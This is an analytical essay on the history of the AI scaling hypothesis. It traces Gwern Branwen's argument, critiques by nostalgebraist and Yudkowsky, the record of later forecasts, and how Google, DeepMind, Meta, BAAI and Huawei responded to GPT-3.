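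The panel's forecasts for programming were too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

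Forecasters have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters was about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasters also disagree more about later years than about the next few months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected AI to complete tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. For eight-hour tasks at the same reliability, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. The leaders of AI labs expected much faster progress than any of these groups. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues noted that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

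## How the hypothesis was argued and spread on rationalist forums

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued from GPT-3 that larger GPTs would approach general intelligence. Brown and colleagues drew no conclusion about AGI from GPT-3, and neither did most AI researchers. The essay is dated May 28, 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, though Branwen kept adding to it until at least December. It became one of the best-known statements of the argument.

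Branwen came to this view slowly. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024), Branwen recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and rejecting their idea that enough computing power would lead to the right algorithm. An interest in LessWrong and AI risk then led Branwen to the blog of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg had updated Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures and predicted a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Over the next decade, Branwen saw networks, datasets and chips grow together while neural networks took on one new task after another. For Branwen, GPT-3 was "the crucial test", because a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scaling didn't work.

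Results changed Branwen's mind, but the idea they confirmed came partly from people interested in AI risk. Branwen also knew of Baidu's 2017 measurements and thinks the paper reporting them should have been the most important of that year. Branwen believes people forgot it because it had no immediate implication. But it did have an implication for readers who were already wondering whether Legg was right.

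### From prediction to intelligence

The argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* concerns what a model must learn in order to keep lowering its loss. Branwen measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the cost of guessing a fair coin flip. The figures are only illustrative:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every character is equally likely |
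| About 5 | Which letters are common, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Style, and a few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person knows |

As training goes on, smaller drops in loss reflect larger gains in understanding. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that doesn't understand pronouns must guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the rule lowers the loss by only 0.014 bits per character. Learning to keep track of who has died in a story lowers it far less, because this so rarely affects a prediction.

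Branwen therefore argues that the remaining gap between a good model and a person contains most of what people call intelligence, such as grasping causes, planning an essay or working out what other people want. Branwen summarizes this as "the last bits are deepest", and sees no basis for denying that a model understands if it can predict any text as well as a person can, including a math lesson or a long conversation.

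Like Sutskever, Branwen argues that a model can't reach a low loss by memorization alone. A network can store thousands of separate sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But the web contains too many sums for a network to store, and at some point the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them. Small models don't reach that point. On this account, few-shot learning appeared in GPT-3 for the same reason. The text contained so many different tasks that learning how to pick up a task helped the model predict the text.

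The rest of the case was empirical. Branwen had expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, because several earlier large models had seemed to benefit less from their size. GPT-3 passed that point and the curve stayed straight. Branwen put its training cost at about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million. That was cheap compared with physics or weapons research, so somebody could afford to test whether the trend continued.

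Branwen also had doubts about the argument from prediction, which was "logically impeccable" but had never been convincing by itself. Theorists know of several algorithms that would be intelligent if they ran on impossibly large computers, and text prediction could have been another. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists. A model might have kept absorbing facts without ever starting to reason, or reasoning might have required an entirely different architecture.

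Branwen answered that GPT-3 had worked, but this showed only that none of these obstacles had appeared yet. Branwen conceded this in a short list of questions and answers. As far as Branwen knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, and nobody could say what a larger model would gain.

### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Branwen compared GPT-2's loss of about 3.3 with GPT-3's of about 1.73, a drop of roughly half. If that drop had brought so much new ability, Branwen asked, what would a further cut of 30% bring?

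These two losses are in different units. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, meaning that its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Branwen took the base-2 logarithm of 10, which gives a loss in bits. The 1.73 comes from OpenAI's formula for GPT-3, which uses natural logarithms and so gives a loss in nats, as Kaplan and colleagues specify in their notation. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

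| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's comparison | 3.32 bits | 1.73 nats | 48% |
| Both in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Both in bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |

The loss therefore fell by about a quarter. The figure is approximate because OpenAI didn't test the two models on the same text.

The corrected figure partly helps Branwen's argument. OpenAI's formula predicted that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut the loss by a further 28%. That would have been a slightly larger step than the last one, though Branwen presented it as smaller. But GPT-3's abilities had changed a great deal while its loss had changed less than Branwen thought, which makes loss a poorer guide to ability.

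Branwen also guessed from patchy data that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had found in 2018, a training run would reach that level in 2027, but Branwen doubted that the doubling could continue at that rate. If the cost of a given result halved every 16 months, the cost of closing the gap would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038.

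Human-level prediction was probably the wrong target. GPT-3's loss of 2.5 bits per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character, since a token averages about four characters. That is already below the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people, although the texts differ. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues later tested people directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) and found that people did worse than even quite small models. A model can evidently make up for poor understanding with an enormous memory for how people write. It can therefore match people at prediction long before it can reason as well as they do, although further gains might still require understanding, as Branwen argued.

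### nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, answered this argument at length in an unfinished essay signed "nost". Nostalgebraist accepted every step except the last, that each affordable increase in scale makes models smarter by enough to matter. Most of the abilities people care about might appear only with the last small reduction in loss. AGI could be close if that reduction took ten times the compute, but the argument would have no practical importance if it took a hundred more tenfold increases.

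nost also thought nobody had properly tested how much smarter GPT-3 was than GPT-2. A scientist who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. GPT-3 had no such reason to show what it could do. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, much of it by people who make mistakes, so a wrong answer could be a good continuation. And when a larger model did better on a prompt, it might have become better at the task or only better at guessing what the questioner wanted.

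Another pseudonymous writer, janus, had found a case of this in translation. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 sometimes followed a French sentence with a blank line or more French instead of a translation.

nost expected improvement to be gradual. The training objective penalizes a model most for its worst predictions, so extra capacity goes first to its weakest subjects. A larger model should therefore get slightly better at everything. This matched the critic's experience of running a blog-writing bot on a series of models from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. The bot made more sense at the end, but the critic couldn't name anything it had learned at any one step. OpenAI had suggested that a model needed about 3 billion parameters to know the order of the US presidents. When nost gave smaller models a list to continue, the right name was often among their ten likeliest guesses.

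New test results weakened the point about gradual improvement. In notes from November 2021, nost mentioned early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. A reader later added that the performance of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, seemed to have jumped on about a quarter of the tasks. All-or-nothing scoring explains some of these jumps, but probably not all.

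Branwen thought both sides put too much weight on smooth curves. In a forum discussion in late 2021, one participant plotted scores on a standard language test and argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted few-shot learning from that plot, or could say which ability would come next. The reply is a good answer to someone who thinks GPT-3 was unremarkable, but it also implies that AGI is hard to forecast, since AGI is an ability too.

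### Yudkowsky's doubts

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and did more than anyone to make AI risk a subject there, but he didn't promote scaling. In 2008 he complained that people were still selling neural networks as a revolutionary idea, though they had not produced real AI in 30 years. He also considered them too opaque to make safe. Branwen has argued that safety was Yudkowsky's main objection and that his mistake, which nearly everyone shared, was about timing. Other forum members remember something more like a general prejudice against neural networks.

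In a series of published conversations in late 2021, Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 counted against his views. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Amodei's position, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. It didn't convince him that the same architecture with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would perform like a human. He had his own ideas about how to build AGI by other means, but he wouldn't describe them because publishing them would be dangerous if they were right.

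Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had learned to think shallowly about a great many subjects, and he called it "Not Science Yet". When Ngo asked about a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, Yudkowsky asked whether it would make new points or repeat ones from the internet. He thought repetition, however fluent, would not enable it to invent anything. He also expected a threshold on the way to general intelligence, as there had been in human evolution, and thought people imagined a smooth path only because they didn't know the details.

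Ngo found it hard to turn this into a test. Yudkowsky conceded that a system without real scientific ability might get papers past reviewers, so even accepted papers wouldn't settle their disagreement. He was more definite in March 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought this approach would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning about AI, doubted the scaling hypothesis for at least a year after GPT-3, while Branwen, who shared many of his worries, accepted it at once. A lab that took its technical advice from Yudkowsky in 2020 would probably not have built a larger GPT.

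### The record from 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 Gwern reviewed the hypothesis and made new predictions, adding notes in 2025 on how they had turned out. Some can now be checked against later events as well:

| Prediction | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few organizations would change their approach because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race | 2020 | Right for about two years, then wrong |
| Big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | 2022 | Wrong after ChatGPT |
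| Getting models to reason in steps would bring further large gains | 2022 | Right |
| Automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden leap | 2022 | Right |
| Models would learn continually if their training never stopped | 2022 | Supported by research but not in practical use by 2025 |
| The largest vision models would resist images designed to fool them | 2022 | Unproven in 2025, after researchers had largely moved on |

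Branwen predicted the abilities of models more accurately than the behavior of companies. According to the notes, the most important mistake was the prediction about public access.

The first serious setback for scaling came in late 2024. The Information reported in November that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the main training run on ordinary text, had leveled off. He said the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and researchers were now looking for the next thing. That December he told a conference that computing power was still growing but there was only one internet to train on.

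Sutskever had argued for more compute since 2017, so his change of emphasis carries some weight. But his new company had much less compute than OpenAI, so it suited him to say that ideas mattered again, just as the opposite view had suited him when OpenAI needed money.

The reports were consistent with the scaling laws. On GPT-3's curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%, which a lab could easily consider a poor return. The loss could keep falling as predicted without making the model noticeably smarter at a price the lab was willing to pay, which is close to the problem nost had described.

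By then OpenAI had found another way to use compute. It had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason through each question. On a qualifying exam for the US math olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, a model without this training.

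Rewarding a model for correct answers, much like putting food at the end of the maze, apparently brought out some reasoning ability that pretrained models already had but ordinary prompts hadn't revealed, though the new training may have added more. *The Scaling Hypothesis* fits this history fairly well. Using an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Branwen had described learning from raw text as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Still, labs needed a second kind of training with a different objective, so this history is evidence for general methods and large amounts of compute but not for text prediction alone.

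The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder to dismiss as fluent repetition. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Still, Yudkowsky had asked whether a future GPT would make points that nobody had made before, and AI models have now done so in mathematics.

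It is less clear how much of this came from scale. Jared Kaplan, lead author on the scaling-laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

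That limit is only about 320 times GPT-3's training compute. On GPT-3's scaling curve, 320 times the compute would cut the loss by about 24%, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. 2026 models are further ahead of GPT-3 than that, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from better methods and data. The comparison leaves out the compute models use while answering, and Kaplan's figure doesn't cover unreleased models.

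Outside estimates also show fast progress in algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. The range was wide, from 2 to 22 months. The paper also concluded that larger training runs had contributed even more than algorithms over that period. A later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), was about sixfold per year.

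If Kaplan is right, the strong scaling hypothesis was incomplete, because labs did much more than train larger versions of one architecture. But better algorithms also depend on compute. Branwen told Patel that published papers don't show how much trial and error a new method takes, and that researchers without enough compute often give up on ideas that would have worked. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On that view, compute still drives progress, partly through the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

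### How the idea travelled

OpenAI's leaders believed in scaling before Branwen wrote about it, so *The Scaling Hypothesis* can't explain why they built GPT-2 or GPT-3. Branwen was partly reporting their conviction to outsiders and contrasting it with attitudes at Google and DeepMind. The forums had earlier helped circulate the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis also drew on a 2015 LessWrong essay, "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", which treated the brain as one general learning system rather than a collection of specialized parts.

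After 2020, people who would never have opened the original papers could also follow the research through forum posts. *the scaling inconsistency*, for instance, is a long post on the conflict between OpenAI's compute and data laws. It also reports that models of images and math problems follow the same patterns as models of text, which suggested that the laws weren't specific to language.

Some people who argued about scaling on the forums later joined leading labs. Andy Jones, who wrote on LessWrong in July 2020 that companies could already afford much larger models, later joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote forum posts about what far more compute might make possible, joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024. He then co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI that US Vice President JD Vance said he had read. The labs thus gained staff from the forums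 who already took scaling seriously. But most of them joined to work on safety or policy, and there is no sign that they decided how much the labs spent on training.

There is little evidence that Branwen personally changed minds in the labs. Patel says in the introduction to the interview that Branwen "deeply influenced the people building AGI" but doesn't name any of them. Branwen reports receiving more than $100,000 in donations over the next few years, which is good evidence of popularity, but to show influence we would need a researcher or executive to describe a decision they made differently because of the essay.

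EleutherAI is a better-documented case of people acting on the idea. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it as a volunteer group on Discord in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Gao, who wrote as bmk, is one of the two people nostalgebraist credits with the enthusiasts' argument. In 2021 the group released models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist's bot ran on both. The group released a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022 but never built one as large as GPT-3.

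EleutherAI's founders were worried about AI risk. Leahy argued that safety researchers needed access to large models in order to study them, and later started a safety company. Gao went to OpenAI to work on alignment. But GPT-3 also gave them an obvious reason to start, and the group traces its beginning to a chat message about a Google paper on very large models. Branwen may have encouraged them, but they might have started without him. Their clearest effect on the industry came from the Pile, a large collection of text they assembled. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta all used parts of it to train language models.

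The most widely read later version of the argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and attributed the difference to growth in compute, more efficient algorithms and techniques that made models more useful. If these trends continued, he wrote, another jump of the same size would follow by 2027, which made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He filled the gap nost had found in the argument by assuming that each further increase in effective compute would add about as much intelligence as the last. Branwen now refers readers of *The Scaling Hypothesis* to *Situational Awareness*, although that doesn't show that Aschenbrenner got the idea from Branwen's essay.

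His essay had at least one traceable effect on spending, because he used its thesis to raise money for an investment firm of the same name. But the largest technology companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers when he published it.

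## How Google, DeepMind, Meta and Chinese labs responded

Google, Meta and several Chinese organizations could read the same papers as everyone on the forums, and some had more money and chips than OpenAI. If GPT-3 was enough to persuade a well-funded lab that AGI was near, these organizations should have started much larger projects soon after May 2020, as one researcher publicly predicted they would.

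### Andy Jones's forecast

In July 2020 Andy Jones, then a machine learning researcher in London, published *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong. An overhang is a period in which people could already build a far more powerful AI but haven't realized they can. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

Jones based the forecast on a comparison of budgets, estimating that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings, so a $1 billion model would cost about 2.5% of one company's yearly total. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, which Jones thought would take longer to reach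 the market than such a model would.

Jones estimated that compute cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day on the chips of the time and could in theory cost as little as $25. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A run 100 times larger would cost about $364 million at the higher price and $9 million at the lower, though Jones doubted anyone could get near the lower price.

Jones also considered what might get in the way. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter, so a project 100 times larger would need a whole quarter's supply. Nobody knew how well engineers could link so many chips together. Competition might also drive down the price of such models until no company made much profit. Jones thought some of these problems could cause delays but didn't expect any to stop a determined company.

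Nine months later no company had announced anything close. In a follow-up comment, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears" and that persuading the people with the budgets was "much harder than I thought". Jones had expected others to react to GPT-3 in much the same way, but knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people who had thought about AI risk for years.

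Jones was right that the companies could afford it. The forecast failed mainly because Jones assumed that executives would see GPT-3 the same way. Jones still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months, and Google came close a year later.

### What the labs built

Branwen noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that by October 26, 2020, five months after GPT-3, no new model had come close to it. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced that February.

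The count covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parts for each token, so it can have an enormous number of parameters and still take relatively little compute to train. Google had described one with 600 billion parameters in June 2020. Branwen left such models out because they probably don't learn the same things as a dense model with the same number of parameters.

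DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. It had therefore trained a model larger than GPT-3 within about seven months of GPT-3's release, but an outsider relying on announcements would have thought it was doing nothing in response until the end of 2021.

The table lists the best-known large models that followed. Most of the compute figures were calculated from the amounts of text the makers reported, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

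| Announced | Model and maker | Parameters | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | Reason the makers gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer, Google | 1.6 trillion, mixture of experts | 0.3 | Adding parameters without adding computation per token |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α, Huawei and partners | 200 billion | Under 0.2 | Few-shot learning in Chinese, on Huawei's chips and software |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 1.75 trillion, mixture of experts | Unpublished | A base for Chinese AI applications, and a path to AGI |
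| August 2021 | Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | 1.0 | Selling access to developers and changing how people read and write |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing, Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 2.7 | Advancing language generation and the systems for training it |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | 1.6 | A step toward intelligent communication systems |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | 540 billion | 8.0 | Learning how scale affects few-shot learning |
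| May 2022 | OPT, Meta | 175 billion | About 1 | Letting outside researchers study a model like GPT-3 |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | 130 billion | 1.0 | An open Chinese and English model at least as good as GPT-3 |

Most of these projects look more like attempts to match GPT-3 than bets on AGI. Meta used exactly the same number of parameters, AI21 used 3 billion more, and Tsinghua's researchers named GPT-3 as the model to equal. After 2020, labs trained many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but few in between. This is partly because models above about 20 billion parameters need different methods of dividing the work among chips, which makes medium-sized ones poor value, and partly because GPT-3 had set a size for other labs to beat.

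Parameter counts attracted more publicity than compute. PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3, but Huawei trained it on about a fifth of a token per parameter. In late 2021 Alibaba announced that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model in ten days on 512 chips. The model had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. A lab that wanted the most capable model for its money would have used fewer parameters and more training data.

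A company can copy a competitor for ordinary commercial reasons. Another participant in the 2020 forum discussions argued that everyone could see bigger models were better, and that companies did not need a theory of intelligence to keep enlarging theirs to stay competitive. In this view, OpenAI differed from the others only in its willingness to make one huge increase instead of many small ones. The table supports this, since compute in the largest announced training run grew about eightfold in two years.

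OpenAI's own GPT-4 came nearest to Jones's forecast. It finished training in August 2022, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 60 to 70 times GPT-3's compute.

### Google's believers and its budget

Branwen thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculation, and that it built mixture-of-experts models mostly because they might be useful in Google Translate. In Branwen's view, OpenAI's competitors had the money, chips and staff but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

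David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's work on large language models for about a year. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalls that Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips at prices set by supply and demand, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own experiments.

At least one person at Google had wanted to build much larger models for years. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, was talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Shazeer would do it first. Luan thinks if Google had given Shazeer half its AI chips, "they would have destroyed us".

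Luan had pushed OpenAI to concentrate on a few big projects, so he may be inclined to think that this decided the outcome. But Google's own figures also suggest that a shortage of chips wasn't the obstacle. Google trained Meena, a chatbot it announced in January 2020, with about a third as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3. A team at Google could evidently get compute on roughly the right scale, but used it for a conversational model with only 2.6 billion parameters.

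Shazeer had no known ties to risk-concerned circles, so he is a good example of someone who came to believe in scale without them. It is less clear that he expected AGI soon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had predicted in a memo that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars, but that was a forecast about a product rather than about AGI.

In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company "for sure messed up". He said that after publishing the transformer paper in 2017, Google "didn't take it all that seriously" and didn't necessarily invest in scaling up compute. He added that it was too scared to show people chatbots because they "say dumb things". Brin was partly criticizing himself, which makes his account more believable, although Google had caught up by then, so he risked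 less by being frank.

Fear of bad publicity affected what Google released more than what it trained. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, reports that Shazeer left because Google refused to release a chatbot he had built. He started Character.AI, and Google later brought him back through a $2.7 billion deal with the company. A wary company could still train large models in private, as Google did with PaLM.

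These explanations mostly agree. An internal market for chips is a sensible way to run a lab whose leaders don't know which project deserves the most chips, and it prevents a very large bet only until they decide to make one. Google's leaders made that decision after ChatGPT. Gwern writes in a later note that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and told DeepMind to focus on Gemini, a competing language model. In nearly three years, GPT-3 and the scaling laws had not led to a reorganization on that scale.

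Google trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed, using eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Published results were therefore enough to persuade Google to build larger models, but not to persuade its leaders to reorganize the company around them.

Although Google spends enormous sums on data centers, Brin still doesn't seem to hold the strong scaling hypothesis. He told the Stanford audience that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the past decade or so, and he called extra compute "the dessert" after the main course of algorithmic work.

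### DeepMind's different route to AGI

DeepMind had believed in AGI since its founding in 2010, and Shane Legg's forecasts were based largely on the growth of computing power. But the company mostly pursued AGI through game-playing programs, reinforcement learning and ideas from neuroscience. Branwen argued that DeepMind didn't build GPT-3 because its leaders, especially Demis Hassabis, held the weak scaling hypothesis and expected to invent the parts of a mind one at a time.

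*The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, quotes a speaker, apparently Hassabis, who was surprised by how well language models worked. The speaker says that training a model on 14 trillion words might have produced a "pathetic" result, which would have shown that researchers were still many orders of magnitude away. "That is what I would have expected," the speaker says, and calls the models "unreasonably effective".

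*Book review*, a LessWrong post, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling laws around 2019. That seems fair, but DeepMind had good reasons to trust its own approach. In November 2020, while DeepMind was training Gopher, its AlphaFold 2 won a major competition in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years.

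Gopher shows that DeepMind changed course faster than Branwen expected. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than earlier very large models on many tasks, especially questions about specialized subjects such as science and the humanities. It was only about as good as they were at logical reasoning and mathematics. These results gave DeepMind a reason to continue, but they could also be taken as support for the view that reasoning would need a separate invention.

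DeepMind also had closer ties to people worried about AI risk than any other lab in this section. In 2011 Legg told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor and was also funding Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has donated heavily to work on AI risk, invested too.

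DeepMind had such ties, but they were not enough to make it one of the first labs to bet on language models. Its leaders knew the arguments for AGI and took the dangers seriously, but thought a different approach was more likely to achieve it. Their concern about risk gave them a reason to care about AGI but did not help them decide how to build it.

These ties may have helped once GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving is listed last on the Gopher paper, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and written a 2018 paper with Christiano and Amodei on making AI systems debate each other, so he brought experience from a lab that already took language models seriously. DeepMind would probably have noticed GPT-3 without him, since every large lab had noticed it by then.

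Google Brain had weaker ties. Amodei and Olah both worked there before moving to OpenAI, but there is no sign that Google's executives listened to them about scaling.

### Meta's late turn

Meta (called Facebook until 2021) had one of the world's best AI research groups, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, didn't think language models would lead to human-level intelligence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* dismisses the group as uninterested. Two years later, Branwen was more puzzled than dismissive, because the company was buying large numbers of chips and its best research depended on scale. Branwen guessed that LeCun's open skepticism discouraged researchers from proposing projects explicitly about scaling.

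Meta released OPT in May 2022, saying it wanted outsiders to be able to study a kind of model that only a few companies could afford to build. Meta could want this without believing that larger versions would become AGI.

*Just Pivot to AI*, a forum post from early 2023, says that ChatGPT convinced Meta's AI researchers that scaling might lead to greater-than-human intelligence, and that they held internal meetings to sound the alarm. The post gives no source, so it is weak evidence, but the timing fits. Meta trained its first LLaMA models between December 2022 and February 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced a new product group for generative AI at the end of February.

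Zuckerberg publicly adopted AGI as a goal in January 2024. He said Meta wanted to build general intelligence and share it openly, and that it would have about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year. He gave The Verge two reasons: Meta had decided that the products it wanted would need general intelligence, and the best researchers wanted to work on the more ambitious problems. He didn't claim that a scaling law had convinced him that AGI was close.

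He told Patel that April how he had come to this view. Meta had at first seen little need for its models to write code, since few people ask for that in a messaging app. Then it found that training on code made them better at reasoning about other subjects. He also realized that even a customer service assistant has to plan and handle complicated requests. Evidence did persuade him, but it came from Meta's own product work, almost four years after GPT-3.

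Meta's stock of chips shows even more clearly that heavy spending doesn't always reflect a belief in AGI. Zuckerberg said that Meta ordered many of them in 2022 because its short-video service, Reels, was losing to TikTok and needed better recommendations. He doubled the order in case another project of that size came along.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that superintelligence was "now in sight", and Meta was offering huge pay packages to researchers at competing labs. Meta had no evident ties to risk-concerned circles, and LeCun was one of those circles' best-known critics, so its leaders came to want AGI without being persuaded by people who feared it. But they did so after OpenAI had shown there was a market, so Meta's history doesn't show what the company would have done if nobody else had built GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

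### BAAI, Huawei and DeepSeek

Gwern Branwen was unsure what to make of China in 2020. Its AI companies seemed interested in AGI and less hostile to the idea than Western researchers, and Baidu had published its scaling curves years earlier. But there was so much money in surveillance and online shopping that other research got neglected. In 2022 Branwen found the output of PanGu and Wu Dao underwhelming and worried that Chinese research was becoming more secretive.

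The clearest early statement about AGI came from BAAI, a research institute backed by the Chinese government. At the presentation of Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021, BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that the way to AGI was "big models and big computer". He also compared the project to a power plant that would supply AI to the rest of the economy. His view of AGI, stated a year after GPT-3 and well before ChatGPT, was close to the strong scaling hypothesis.

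BAAI was also trying to justify a large public project, and the comparison to a power plant would have justified it even if AGI never came. There is no sign that people worried about the dangers of AGI had persuaded the institute to build large models, and GPT-3 is a simpler explanation. The institute did know something of the debate about those dangers, since the Beijing AI Principles, which it published with universities and companies in 2019, encouraged research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence.

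Huawei made a more practical case for large models. The PanGu-α paper credits GPT-3 with showing what few-shot learning could do and describes training a similar model for Chinese on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States had cut the company off from much foreign chip technology, so it had a strong reason to show that its own chips could do the job. Huawei still presented its models as tools for industry after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 Zhang Ping'an, head of its cloud business, said the newest Pangu models had no time to write poetry because they were meant for work in industries such as mining and weather forecasting.

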